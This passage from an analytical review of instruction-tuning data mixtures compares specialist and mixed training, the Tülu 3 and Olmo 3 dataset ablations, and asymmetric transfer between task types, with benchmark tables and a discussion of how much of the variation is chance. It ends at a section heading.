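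Whether mixed training helps also depends on the test. On MBPP, a set of about a thousand beginner-level Python problems, the 7B model trained on 1/16 of the data scored 18.4% after mixed training and 16.6% after training on code alone. The two scores were equal with a quarter of the data, and the mixed model was 2.2 points behind with all of it. On HumanEval, the mixed model was already worse than the code-only model at 1/16 of the data.

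### Specialists and the mixed model at full size

Developers who have large datasets for every skill are mainly interested in the right-hand column. These are the actual scores from the paper's main table, with the specialist first and the mixed model second:

| Model | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) | MT-Bench (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 49.10 → 47.53 | 18.40 → 14.63 | 5.88 → 5.76 |
| 13B | 51.40 → 50.94 | 17.10 → 19.50 | 6.13 → 5.73 |
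| 33B | 57.91 → 56.69 | 26.82 → 18.90 | 6.63 → 6.07 |

The math losses are modest and much smaller than the loss from training on code, math and chat one after another, which left the 7B model at 31.39% on GSM8K. The loss in chat scores on MT-Bench grows with model size, from 0.12 at 7B to 0.56 at 33B. Because MT-Bench scores fluctuate, Dong and colleagues averaged three measurements, which makes this trend more trustworthy than a single comparison would be.

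Mixing lowers the number of solved code problems from 30 to 24 at 7B but raises it from 28 to 32 at 13B. The 13B gain is the only exception to the losses in the main table. But a table in the appendix shows a loss instead, with 18.4% (30 problems) for the 13B specialist and 17.1% (28 problems) for the mixed model. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Neither version of the 13B result is good evidence, since a difference of two or four problems between single runs could easily be chance.

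The paper provides a rough check on the size of such chance differences because it reports two results for the same 7B mixture with 1/64 of every dataset. The model solved 24 problems in one and 20 in the other, possibly because the two runs used different random samples of the data. This four-problem difference is as large as the 13B gain and two-thirds as large as the 7B loss. The two GSM8K scores differed by only 0.5 points.

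The drop at 33B is harder to dismiss. The mixed model solved 31 problems, while the code specialist solved 44. The 33B chat specialist solved 40 without training on any of the Code Alpaca data. The mixed model also did worse than the 33B model trained on 1/16 of the same mixture, which solved 44, even though the mixed model had more of every kind of data, including code.

Math data may be responsible, since it makes up half of the mixture and the 33B math specialist solved only about 25 problems. Training a 33B model on code and chat alone would have tested this directly, but Dong and colleagues did not do so.

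### Whether the amount or the ratio matters

Dong and colleagues next asked whether the losses come from the amount of other data or from its ratio to a skill's own data. They combined math and code into one "specialized" source and used ShareGPT chats as the "general" source. In the first set of runs, they kept all the specialized data and reduced the chat data in steps to 1/256. In the second, they kept all the chat data and reduced the specialized data. In the third, they again reduced the specialized data, but with the chat data fixed at 1/64 of its full size, or 1,344 chats.

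The second and third sets show how math performance changes with the amount of chat data. All scores below are for the 7B model on GSM8K. In the two right-hand columns, the amounts of code and math data shrink together.

| Math solutions | Math only | With 1,344 chats | With 86,060 chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430 | 12.70 | 18.27 | 16.52 |
| 1,720 | 22.71 | 26.23 | 25.17 |
| 6,883 | 35.90 | 33.81 | 33.20 |
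| 27,535 | 43.37 | 43.29 | 41.31 |
| 110,142 | 49.10 | 47.68 | 47.53 |

A 64-fold increase in chat data lowers the math score in every row, but by only 1.1 points on average. Adding math data (moving down a column) raises it by about 30 points. The top row also helps explain the early benefit of mixing. With 430 math solutions, the model scored 14.78 when trained with 336 chats and 18.27 with 1,344, and a further 84,700 chats brought no improvement. Additional chats seem to stop improving math at about the same point as they stop improving chat itself, as one would expect if they were mainly teaching the model how to answer a question at all.

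Chat scores depended even less on the other data. When trained on all of ShareGPT, the 7B model scored between 5.76 and 5.84 on MT-Bench, whether it was also trained on 1/256 of the math and code data or all of it. With 1,344 chats it scored between 5.07 and 5.17, and a model trained on those chats alone scored 5.11.

From these runs, Dong and colleagues conclude that the amount of data matters and the ratio is insignificant, except for code, where they see noticeable fluctuations. They attribute the fluctuations to the code in ShareGPT. But when they changed the amount of chat data and kept all the specialized data, the code score varied by only three problems, less than the four-problem difference between the two runs of the same recipe.

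The design cannot fully separate amount from ratio. If a mixture has $n$ examples for one skill and $m$ examples of other data, reducing $m$ while keeping $n$ fixed changes both the ratio, $m/n$, and the total, $m+n$, so the experiment can't show which one caused a change in the score. No other design could fully separate them, because the ratio and the total together determine $n$ and $m$. For example, two mixtures with the same total and different ratios must also have different amounts of the skill's own data.

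The amount of a skill's own data matters most. In these runs, the 7B model lost very little math or chat skill when the data for that skill stayed the same and other data increased, so it is hard to attribute the losses to too much other data. With all the math and code data, the model scored 48.5% on GSM8K when it had 336 chats and 47.5% when it had 86,060, compared with 49.1% for the math specialist.

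That conclusion applies only to the 7B model, because Dong and colleagues did not report the ratio runs at the larger sizes. Mixing lowered the 7B model's MT-Bench score by just 0.12 and its HumanEval score by six problems, compared with 0.56 and 13 problems for the 33B model. The ratio may matter more where the conflict is stronger. Combining math and code also hides any effect the two have on each other.

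In an appendix, Dong and colleagues also trained the 7B model on equal numbers of examples from each dataset instead of equal fractions. At the 1/16 level, this increased the code data from 1,251 examples to 6,883, but the model still solved 15 HumanEval problems. The math and chat scores also changed little. They take this as further evidence that the proportions are unimportant. For code, it may only mean that a small model learns little from Code Alpaca that HumanEval can detect.

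### Taking code and math out of the chat data

Dong and colleagues repeated the mixed runs with the 7B model after filtering the code and math conversations out of ShareGPT, which left about 63,000 of its 86,000 examples. With the full datasets, the filtering raised the mixed model's GSM8K score from 47.53% to 49.05%, nearly matching the math specialist's 49.10%. On HumanEval, the mixed model solved 29 problems instead of 24, one fewer than the code specialist. Its chat score rose slightly, from 5.76 to 5.80, even though it had lost more than a quarter of its chat data.

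The math result also held in the smaller runs. At a quarter and 1/16 of the data, the filtered mixture came within 0.4 points of the math specialist, while the unfiltered mixture was 1.4 and 2.9 points behind. Because the result held at three amounts of data, it is less likely to be due to chance than a result from a single run.

The ratio runs partly control for the smaller amount of chat data. When Dong and colleagues randomly cut ShareGPT to a quarter of its size, removing some 64,500 examples, the 7B model scored 48.4% on GSM8K and solved 26 HumanEval problems. When they cut it to 336 examples, the model scored 48.5% and solved 27. Removing the 23,000 conversations about code and math helped at least as much as removing nearly all of ShareGPT. So most of the harm that chat data did to math and code probably came from those conversations, which make up about a quarter of ShareGPT, although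 the differences between these runs are small.

This fits Dong and colleagues' explanation that the datasets conflict because their answers differ in style. If so, someone building a mixture could fix the source of the conflict fairly easily by filtering or rewriting a minority of the chat data.

Dong and colleagues write that the gains from mixing remained stable after filtering. With little data, this was true for math, but the apparent gain in code shrank. At 1/64 of the data, the filter reduced the number of HumanEval problems solved from 24 to 18. The specialist had solved 15, so two-thirds of the gain disappeared. Some of that gain may have come from the code in ShareGPT, which would be useful to a model with only 312 other code examples. But a change of six problems is again not much larger than the chance variation between repeated runs of the same recipe.

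### Why a larger budget can favor more tasks

The more recent *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning* (Jung and Jung, 2026) seems to have found the opposite pattern. It reports that mixtures of one or two tasks work best with small datasets and that mixtures of three work best with larger ones. The tasks are programming, math problems, history questions, grammar correction and creative writing. Jung and Jung extracted the examples automatically from unlabeled instruction data, starting from a few sample instructions for each task.

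Siboni and Rostami describe Jung and Jung's design as training on every subset of the five tasks at four budgets and testing on the same five. Jung and Jung tested 51 mixtures, but five tasks have only 31 possible subsets, so some mixtures presumably contain the same tasks in different proportions.

The results of the two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Dong and colleagues add the other datasets on top of a skill's own data, whereas under a fixed data budget every new task takes examples away from the others. With a small budget, splitting the data may leave each task with too few examples to learn from. With a larger budget, some tasks will have stopped improving, so the developer can give part of their share to another task with little loss in performance. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, chat is one such task, and most of its share could go to others.

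Their results also show that whether mixing skills seems to help or hurt math depends on the comparison. In the run with equal numbers of examples, the 7B model trained on 430 examples for each of the three skills and scored 16.7% on GSM8K, 4 points better than the specialist trained on the same 430 math solutions. But a developer training on 1,290 examples in total could have used only math. The specialist closest to that size trained on 1,720 solutions and scored 22.7%, 6 points above the mixed model, though some of that gap comes from having a third more data in total.

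Jung and Jung also found that programming and math helped each other, while programming and creative writing interfered with each other. This interference resembles the conflict that Dong and colleagues suspected between code and chat, although creative writing is a much narrower category than the conversations in ShareGPT.

The best number of tasks is also hard to interpret because tasks differ. Siboni and Rostami point out that the trend could equally come from the average added task becoming more useful as the budget grows. The order in which tasks are added can matter too. The method in *SMART* (2024), which chooses both the tasks and the examples in a mixture, adds the most representative tasks first. Its scores peaked after the first few tasks and were lower with more. Earlier work had reported continuous but diminishing gains from adding tasks.

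## What happens when one dataset is removed from or added to an open recipe

Dong and colleagues worked with three datasets, but a mixture for a general assistant often has 15 or 20. To learn what each dataset contributes, some open projects have retrained models on their own recipes with one dataset removed or added. They also test skills that the dataset was never meant to teach, so the results can reveal interference in mixtures that developers use.

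In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, the paper that introduced the first Tülu models, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on each of 12 instruction datasets separately and found that no dataset was best on all tests. ShareGPT gave the highest score on AlpacaEval (70.5), and a set of worked reasoning examples gave the highest on GSM8K (40.0). On HumanEval, the general dataset GPT4-Alpaca gave the highest score (36.6), ahead of the specialized Code Alpaca (34.2). Some datasets sharply lowered scores outside their own area. ShareGPT, for example, lowered the score on TyDiQA, a test of question answering in 11 languages, from 43.2 to 30.5.

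Wang and colleagues also trained on two mixtures. The first combined four human-written datasets, and the second added GPT4-Alpaca, Code Alpaca and ShareGPT, which nearly doubled the number of examples. The additions raised HumanEval from 25.0 to 35.9 and AlpacaEval from 35.0 to 56.5, while MMLU and TyDiQA each fell by about a point. The larger mixture had the best average of the models compared, but scored 14 points below ShareGPT alone on AlpacaEval.

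### How the Tülu 3 team built its mixture

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 on the mixture from Tülu 2, the previous version, to see which skills it was weaker at than the best models. They then collected public datasets and generated new ones for each weak skill. They also trained specialist models for every skill to find the rough upper bounds described earlier.

They combined the specialists' mixtures into a first general one, then revised it over several rounds, adding or removing datasets when a skill lagged. They also cut down very large datasets. For example, the final mixture uses 50,000 of the nearly 22 million math problems in OpenMathInstruct 2.

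The work also included removing training prompts that overlapped with the tests, which affected 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR, a math dataset that shared problems with MATH. The first three intermediate mixtures scored progressively higher as data was added, while the next two scored slightly lower after rounds of this cleaning. The final mixture averaged 60.1 on twelve tests with the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 48.3 for the Tülu 2 mixture.

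Lambert and colleagues ran their removal ablations only after settling on this mixture. They had already discarded datasets that didn't help, so the remaining ones were likely to look useful. The ablations are therefore better evidence about these datasets than about math or chat data in general.

### Taking data out of Tülu 3

The team retrained the 8B model four times, each time without one group of data:

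- WildChat, 100,000 conversations between real users and GPT-4.
- The safety data, 110,983 prompts from three datasets.
- The persona data, 284,919 prompts for math, Python and instruction following. GPT-4o wrote these prompts from short descriptions of imaginary people, which made them more varied.
- All the math data, 334,252 prompts, including the math part of the persona data.

The next table gives the full mixture's score and the change after each removal. A minus sign means the removed data had helped. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and PopQA covers facts about specific people and things. BIG-Bench Hard has 23 difficult reasoning tasks, and DROP tests reading comprehension. HumanEval+ uses the HumanEval problems with more thorough checks.

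| Test | Full mixture | No WildChat | No safety data | No persona data | No math data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | −1.6 | −1.3 | +2.1 | +0.3 |
| PopQA | 29.3 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 67.9 | −2.3 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | −0.9 | −1.7 | −1.7 | −0.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 81.4 | −0.7 | −1.8 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
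| GSM8K | 76.2 | −0.4 | +0.7 | +0.6 | −12.1 |
| DROP | 61.3 | −2.0 | −1.9 | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| MATH | 31.5 | +0.3 | +1.1 | −1.4 | −8.0 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | −2.7 | −1.8 | −19.2 | −2.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | −4.9 | 0.0 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| Safety | 93.1 | +2.1 | −18.4 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Average | 60.1 | −1.2 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −1.9 |

Without the math data, GSM8K falls from 76.2 to 64.1 and MATH from 31.5 to 23.5. The other ten scores fall by an average of only 0.2. The largest rise is 1.0, on BIG-Bench Hard, which suggests that the math data wasn't holding other skills back much, even though it made up more than a third of the mixture. But training was also shorter without the math data, which could have hidden a larger benefit from removing it.

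Removing the persona data lowers the IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6. Only 29,980 of the persona prompts, about 3% of the full mixture, target instruction following, so a small dataset can have a large effect when nothing else in the mixture covers its skill. Part of the benefit may be specific to the test, because Lambert and colleagues based these prompts on the 25 types of constraint in IFEval.

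The persona data had much less effect on math. In Lambert and colleagues' table, removing it lowers MATH by 1.4 points and raises GSM8K slightly, from 76.2 to 76.8, although they write that GSM8K drops. The persona datasets supply 219,940 of the mixture's math prompts, about two-thirds. As in the problem of substitutes mentioned earlier, the remaining 114,312 prompts, from OpenMathInstruct 2 and NuminaMath-TIR, were apparently enough to keep math scores almost unchanged.

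TruthfulQA rises from 46.8 to 48.9 without the persona data. The rise probably has more to do with the persona data themselves, or with chance, than with the smaller size of the mixture. Lambert and colleagues did find that TruthfulQA falls as they train on larger samples of their mixture, but taking out the math data shrinks the mixture even more and raises TruthfulQA by only 0.3.

Removing WildChat, the smallest of the four groups, has the broadest effect, lowering ten of the twelve scores. AlpacaEval falls the most, by about two-fifths, from 12.4 to 7.5. The run was only 11% shorter, so the lost training steps are unlikely to explain much of the decline. The lower scores on BIG-Bench Hard, DROP and IFEval suggest that training on varied requests from real users helps with more than conversation.

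The safety score, in contrast, rises from 93.1 to 95.2 without WildChat. GPT-4 answered most of the requests in these conversations, so training on them may make a model somewhat more likely to comply. The higher score may not be an improvement if the model also refuses more harmless requests, and most of the suites in the safety average do not explicitly check for that.

### What "orthogonal" can mean for the safety data

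Lambert and colleagues describe their safety data as generally orthogonal to the rest of the mixture, and the table is largely consistent with this. Removing the safety data causes the largest fall in the average, from 60.1 to 58.0, but most of that fall comes from the safety score. That score drops by 18.4 points and counts for one-twelfth of the average, which accounts for about 1.5 of the 2.1 points. The other eleven scores fall by 0.6 points on average.

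Two vectors are orthogonal when their dot product is zero. Lambert and colleagues did not measure gradients, so their term "orthogonal" can only describe the scores, meaning that the safety data did not noticeably weaken the model's other skills. On average, those skills scored slightly higher with the safety data, but the effect varied by test. Without it, MATH rose by 1.1 points, while HumanEval, DROP and IFEval each fell by nearly 2.

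The result also applies only to this amount and kind of safety data. The safety data included the CoCoNot dataset, and Lambert and colleagues found that its contrasting harmless prompts helped against over-refusal. In some other mixtures, safety data have harmed other skills much more.

The safety score rises in all three runs that keep the safety data and remove something else. This suggests that ordinary training data may slightly reduce refusals, even when safety data have little effect on other skills. The evidence is weak, because two of the rises are less than a point.

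### How much could be chance

Lambert and colleagues trained the 8B model on the full mixture with five random seeds and got average scores between 59.8 and 60.1. The four removals lower the average by 1.2 to 2.1 points, several times that range. These losses are slightly overstated because they are measured from 60.1, the best of the five runs. Measured from the five-run mean of 59.9, each would be about 0.2 points smaller.

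Changes on single tests are harder to judge because the published seed results include only the averages. The five averages have a standard deviation of 0.13. If the tests vary independently, this implies about 0.45 for a typical single test, since averaging twelve scores divides the standard deviation by the square root of twelve. Two runs would then typically differ by about 0.6 points on a test. On that estimate, the two-point falls on BIG-Bench Hard and DROP without WildChat are probably real, while most changes below one point mean little. The estimate is rough because some tests are much noisier than others, and the average can stay steady while individual scores move in opposite directions.

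The 70B model varied far more between runs than the 8B model. Three runs averaged 71.8, 70.0 and 72.6, a range of 2.6 points, wider than any change in the average from removing a dataset from the 8B mix. An ablation with one run per mixture could therefore easily mislead at 70B. Lambert and colleagues released the best single run at each size.

The choice of pretrained model also affects scores. After training on the same full mixture, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4 on MATH, compared with 31.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. That 18-point gap is more than twice the drop in Llama's score from removing all the math data. On GSM8K, the two models were only 3 points apart, and the math data mattered more than the choice of model. A removal ablation on Qwen might well have given different results for MATH.

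### Adding data to a reasoning mixture

The Allen Institute for AI used addition ablations to choose the data for Olmo 3, a family of open models it released in late 2025. It ran one set of ablations for the Think models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer, and another for the Instruct models, which answer directly.

For Think, the base mixture was 100,000 examples from an extended version of OpenThoughts 3, a public dataset of reasoning traces for math, code and science problems. The team added up to 100,000 examples from one other category at a time and trained a version of the older OLMo 2 model on each mixture. In two further runs, it kept the base mixture the same size but replaced its code data with code from another source. The column headings below give the base mixture's scores in parentheses, and the rows give the changes from those scores. ZebraLogic is a logic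 puzzle test.

| Data | MMLU (52.4) | BIG-Bench Hard (48.7) | GPQA (31.0) | ZebraLogic (21.0) | MATH (74.6) | HumanEval (35.4) | MBPP (34.7) | AlpacaEval (19.0) | IFEval (35.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + multilingual (Aya) | +2.0 | +7.0 | +2.9 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −4.9 | +1.3 | +11.2 | +3.9 |
| + chat (WildChat, OpenAssistant) | +5.9 | +4.6 | +0.7 | +4.8 | −0.6 | −6.7 | +3.7 | +19.5 | +13.1 |
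| + persona instructions | +11.7 | +6.4 | +0.3 | +4.1 | −0.1 | −10.4 | −0.8 | +15.2 | +34.7 |
| + safety | +1.4 | +1.0 | −0.9 | +1.0 | −0.4 | −3.7 | −1.6 | +14.0 | +5.2 |
| + SYNTHETIC-2 | +14.1 | +5.3 | +4.5 | +6.8 | +7.4 | +4.2 | +5.0 | +7.9 | +17.7 |
| Code from Nemotron instead | −3.8 | −5.3 | +2.0 | −1.7 | −0.2 | −12.8 | −8.5 | −2.4 | −9.1 |
| Code from Python Algorithms instead | −4.4 | −1.5 | +2.0 | −5.1 | −2.5 | −4.9 | +3.1 | −0.9 | −6.3 |

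Adding the persona instructions raises IFEval from 35.7 to 70.4, as the Tülu 3 removal suggests it would. It also raises MMLU by nearly 12 points, although the persona instructions are not meant to teach facts. The base mixture contains only reasoning problems, so the model may have known many of the answers but failed to give them in the form the test required. Every addition also raises the chat score on AlpacaEval, and even the safety data raise it from 19.0 to 33.0. A model that has seen no ordinary conversation in fine-tuning apparently benefits from almost any examples of it.

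Code is the main exception. HumanEval scores fall when the multilingual, chat, persona or safety data is added, and the persona instructions cause the largest drop, from 35.4 to 25.0. The base mixture keeps all its code examples in these four runs, so the drops cannot come from a loss of code data. Unless they are due to chance, they are signs of interference.

Each HumanEval score in the table corresponds to a whole number of the test's 164 problems, which suggests that the model had one attempt at each problem. The persona run solved 41 problems instead of 58, a large difference even for such a small test. The safety run solved 52, and a difference of six could easily be due to chance.

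MBPP, the other code test, does not show the same losses. With the chat data, HumanEval falls by 6.7 points while MBPP rises by 3.7, so the model is unlikely to have become worse at programming in general. In HumanEval, the model completes a function whose opening lines are given, while in MBPP it works from a description of the task in words. The chat and instruction data may have changed how the model handles HumanEval's kind of prompt, which would be a case of carried-over answer style. Checking the failed HumanEval answers would help show whether the programs were wrong or only badly presented.

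Math scores hardly move. The same four additions change MATH by less than a point, which agrees with the Tülu 3 removals.

SYNTHETIC-2, a collection of verified reasoning examples from the company Prime Intellect, raises all nine scores. It is probably the most similar of the five additions to the base mixture, so its results give some idea of what more training on the base mixture would do. The additions roughly double the number of training examples, so some of the gains in the other rows may come from longer training. A run with another 100,000 examples from the base dataset would have shown how much of the gains longer training explains. If longer training does help HumanEval, as it may have here, the other four kinds of data harmed HumanEval scores more than the table suggests.

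### Changing only where the data come from

The two replacement runs keep the total number of examples the same, so a difference in training length cannot explain their results. Code from Nvidia's Nemotron collection lowers HumanEval from 35.4 to 22.6 and MBPP from 34.7 to 26.2. It also lowers IFEval by 9.1 points and BIG-Bench Hard by 5.3. Code from Python Algorithms, which the Olmo 3 team compiled, improves MBPP but lowers IFEval by 6.3 points and ZebraLogic by 5.1.

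The effect of code data on instruction following therefore depends on the source of the data. The sources differ in their problems and in the models that wrote the answers, and these experiments do not separate the two. But QwQ-32B wrote the answers in both the original code examples and Python Algorithms, so the difference between those two sources more likely comes from the choice of problems or the way the team filtered them.

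The choice of math sources can also affect code scores. *OpenThoughts* (2025), which describes the project behind the Olmo 3 base data, compares models trained on questions from the best 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 math sources. Their average code scores were 12.1, 6.9, 9.0, 12.6 and 11.2 respectively, with stated errors of 0.2 to 0.5. The scores vary by more than those errors can explain, but they don't steadily rise or fall with the number of sources, so the effect probably depends on which questions each source contributed. The math average was highest with one source (60.1) and lowest with 16 (50.3).

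The Olmo 3 team generally found that each dataset helped on at least one test, and it included at least part of every dataset in its final mixture. Helping on one test is very weak evidence that a dataset is useful, because a dataset with no real effect would have an even chance of raising any one score. If the nine scores varied independently, it would raise at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Nemotron code raised only GPQA, by 2 points. GPQA was the noisiest test when the team evaluated the same models repeatedly, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points.

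### Adding data to a general mixture

The ablations for the Instruct models used a different base dataset, which had 100,000 examples from an updated version of the mixture for OLMo 2, the previous model family, and already contained general instruction data. They again fine-tuned OLMo 2, although the released Instruct models started from the Think models' SFT checkpoints. The table has the same layout as the previous one.

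| Data | MMLU (50.0) | BIG-Bench Hard (29.5) | GPQA (25.2) | MATH (6.6) | GSM8K (30.1) | HumanEval (23.2) | AlpacaEval (5.8) | IFEval (61.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + multilingual (Aya) | +1.9 | −1.3 | +2.9 | +0.3 | +1.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| + code | +1.1 | −0.7 | −0.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 | +3.6 | 0.0 | −4.4 |
| + Flan | +1.9 | +5.5 | +1.6 | 0.0 | +4.6 | −1.9 | 0.0 | −1.4 |
| + instruction following | +1.4 | −4.8 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +12.1 | −8.6 | −0.3 | +12.4 |
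| + math | −0.1 | −5.6 | +4.0 | +7.6 | +9.6 | −4.9 | −0.4 | −7.7 |
| + safety | +1.7 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −9.2 | +1.0 | −5.7 |
| + science | +3.4 | −4.2 | +2.9 | +1.7 | +4.8 | −2.5 | +1.0 | −4.4 |
| + WildChat | +1.9 | +1.2 | −1.5 | +0.3 | +2.1 | 0.0 | +13.4 | −2.0 |

Most datasets have the effect their developers intended. WildChat raises AlpacaEval from 5.8 to 19.2, and the math data raise MATH from 6.6 to 14.2. Surprisingly, the instruction-following data raise GSM8K by 12.1 points, more than the math data do, but raise MATH by only 1.3. This suggests that the model could already solve many of the grade-school problems in GSM8K and mainly needed to learn how to present its solutions. A developer who looked only at GSM8K could mistake the 12.1-point rise for a large gain in mathematical ability.

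Every addition except the instruction-following data lowered IFEval, by amounts ranging from 1.4 points with Flan or the multilingual data to 7.7 with math. In the Think experiments, all five additions raised it. The difference probably comes from the base mixtures. The Think base scored 35.7 on IFEval and had no instruction-following data, so chat or safety examples could still teach the model something about following instructions. The Instruct base started at 61.7, so other kinds of data could more easily weaken what the model had already learned. WildChat makes up most of the chat data that raised IFEval by 13.1 points in the Think experiments, but it lowered the score by 2.0 when added to the Instruct base.

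*ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for math and web search, similarly reports that too large a share of long reasoning examples weakened instruction following. The model's developers therefore repeatedly adjusted the proportions of long reasoning, direct answers and instruction-following data before settling on a mixture.

The effects on HumanEval are more consistent across the two sets of Olmo 3 runs. Here only the code data raise the score, and in the Think runs only SYNTHETIC-2 did. The instruction-following data lower it from 23.2 to 14.6, or from 38 solved problems to 24, and the safety data lower it to 23 problems. The loss from instruction-following data is better supported because it is large in both sets of runs, whereas the loss from safety data is 15 problems here but was only six in the Think runs.

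Adding the safety data lowers the average of the eight tests from 29.0 to 27.0, the worst result of any addition. Unlike the Tülu 3 average, this average does not include a safety score, so it reflects any harm to other skills but not any improvement in safety.

### Why removing and adding can disagree

The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 results sometimes show opposite effects for the same kind of data. Adding safety data to the Olmo 3 Instruct base lowered HumanEval by 9.2 points and IFEval by 5.7, but removing safety data from Tülu 3 also lowered both scores, each by nearly 2 points. Similarly, IFEval fell both when the Olmo 3 team added math data and when the math data was removed from Tülu 3.

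These results can all be correct, because the two designs measure different quantities. Let $S(D)$ be the score on some test after training on the data $D$. Removing a dataset $d$ from a full mixture $M$ measures

$$S(M) - S(M \setminus d)$$

and adding it to a smaller base $B$ measures

$$S(B \cup d) - S(B)$$

The gain from adding a dataset equals the loss from removing it if the dataset changes the score by the same amount whatever else the model trains on. This is rarely true of datasets that overlap. Suppose a model scores 40 on a test without any relevant data, 60 with either of two similar datasets, and 62 with both. Adding either dataset to a mixture with neither raises the score by 20 points, but removing either from the full mixture lowers it by only 2. A developer who relied on these single removals might drop both datasets and lose 22 points.

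Tülu 3 contains 142,275 code prompts, which may be enough to prevent most of the harm that safety data would do to coding performance in a smaller mixture. The final Olmo 3 Think mixture includes some data from every dataset that lowered HumanEval scores in the ablations, along with roughly 670,000 code examples. The 7B model scored 88.2 on HumanEval+ after SFT on this mixture. It started from a newer and stronger pretrained model, so the comparison with the ablations is loose, but the losses in those small experiments did not prevent a high score in the final model.

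The amount of data differs, too. Safety data make up 12% of Tülu 3 and only about 4% of the final Think mixture, but they probably made up nearly half of the training set in the addition runs, since the team added up to 100,000 examples to a base of the same size. Safety data may have a much larger or different effect at that share than at 4%. Adding a dataset also makes the training run longer, and removing one makes it shorter, so if the model has not yet trained enough, both ablations will make the dataset look more useful than it is.

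*MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) gives another example of how the rest of the mixture affects what happens when a dataset is removed. It describes a model for phones with about one billion parameters. The developers first trained it on 7.64 million instruction examples from seven datasets. Before a second round of training, they left out each dataset in turn. The losses were greatest without Tülu 3 or Nemotron Science, though they make up only 12% and 6% of the examples. Nemotron Math and Flan together make up about 72%.

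The model may still have needed the math data. The Tülu 3 mixture contains over 300,000 math prompts of its own, which could partly replace Nemotron Math, but Nemotron Math could not replace Tülu 3's chat, safety or instruction-following data. The developers also designed the test for a model that had already completed the first round with all seven datasets, so it mainly measured which data were worth repeating. They needed to know this for the second mixture, which they adjusted accordingly, but they published the results only in a radar chart without exact scores.

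To learn how datasets work in combination, developers would have to train on many combinations. Seven datasets have 128 possible subsets, even before anyone varies the amounts. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a compromise that takes less compute. Ruyi2's developers ran ablations on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, fitted smooth curves to the effect of each category of data and used them to choose the proportions. A curve can show that a category helps up to a certain share and hurts beyond it, which a single removal or addition cannot. The method still depends on the best proportions for small models also suiting larger ones. Dong and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, since mixing hurt their 33B model's performance in code and chat much more than their 7B model's.

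## When one task helps another but is hurt by it

A developer with seven datasets would need 127 training runs to try every combination, even if each combination mixed its datasets equally. Siboni and Rostami train on a sample of the possible mixtures and fit a simple formula that predicts the results of the others. They call the fitted coefficients a transfer map. The map has a separate entry for each task's effect on each other task, so the effect of A on B can differ from the effect of B on A.

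Datasets for different tasks usually differ in subject matter too. To keep the subject matter similar, Siboni and Rostami used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to turn passages from 88 neuroscience papers into eight types of question with answers. Four types have closed answers: filling in a blank, matching terms to definitions, multiple choice with one correct option, and multiple choice with several. The other four need written answers: defining a term, explaining a cause, critiquing a study's methods, and answering multi-hop questions, which require combining two pieces of evidence. The 14,618 test questions come from 22 newer papers.

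Each run trains on 6,000 examples, split equally among the chosen types (the sources). It leaves out the type under test (the target), so the target's score depends only on what the model learned from other tasks. The study has 751 runs, on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 24 billion. All runs use LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices.

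For each target $T$, Siboni and Rostami fit the regression

$$y_T(M) = \mu_T + \sum_S \beta_{S \to T}\, z_S + \varepsilon$$

Here $y_T(M)$ is the accuracy on the target after training on mixture $M$, $\mu_T$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The variable $z_S$ is 1 if the mixture includes source $S$ and 0 if not, so $\beta_{S \to T}$ is the change in accuracy from including that source. Because the budget is fixed, that change includes the effect of having fewer examples from the other sources.

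The map shows centered coefficients, each of which is a source's coefficient minus the average coefficient for the same target. This is the change in accuracy on the target when that source replaces an average source. On Qwen3-32B, for example, including multi-hop questions lowers accuracy on definitions by 1.92 points. The average source lowers it by 0.68, so the centered coefficient is −1.24.

### The two directions of a pair

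The table gives the centered effects, in points, for the five pairs with the largest differences between directions on Qwen3-32B.

| A | B | Effect of A on B | Effect of B on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions | Explanations | +10.71 | +2.55 |
| Definitions | Multi-hop questions | +5.27 | −1.24 |
| Critiques | Multi-hop questions | −9.72 | −3.85 |
| Explanations | Critiques | +3.11 | −2.37 |
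| Definitions | Explanations | +2.49 | −2.25 |

The eight tasks form 28 pairs. In 14 of them, the 95% interval for the difference between the effects in the two directions excludes zero. Chance would produce one or two such pairs. In three pairs, the two effects have opposite signs and both their intervals exclude zero. For Mistral, the corresponding counts are 13 and four, although one of the four involves only tiny effects.

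Definitions and multi-hop questions are the clearest example. Using definitions in place of an average source raises multi-hop accuracy by 5.3 points, while adding multi-hop questions to a mixture lowers accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. These figures have different baselines, but the effects have opposite signs on either baseline. When both are measured as the effect of adding data to a mixture, without centering, they are about +5.1 and −1.9 points.

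The reversal between explanations and critiques is weaker, because training on critiques leaves accuracy on explanations almost unchanged. The average source raises that accuracy by 2.40 points, and critiques do 2.37 points worse than average.

Some of the difference between directions may also come from the tests. Average accuracy on definitions stays between 29% and 32% at every mixture size, while accuracy on explanations climbs from 21% to 36%. Any data source will seem to have little effect on a score that hardly changes. This could explain why one effect is larger than the other, but not why one is positive and the other negative.

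### Asymmetry between separate datasets

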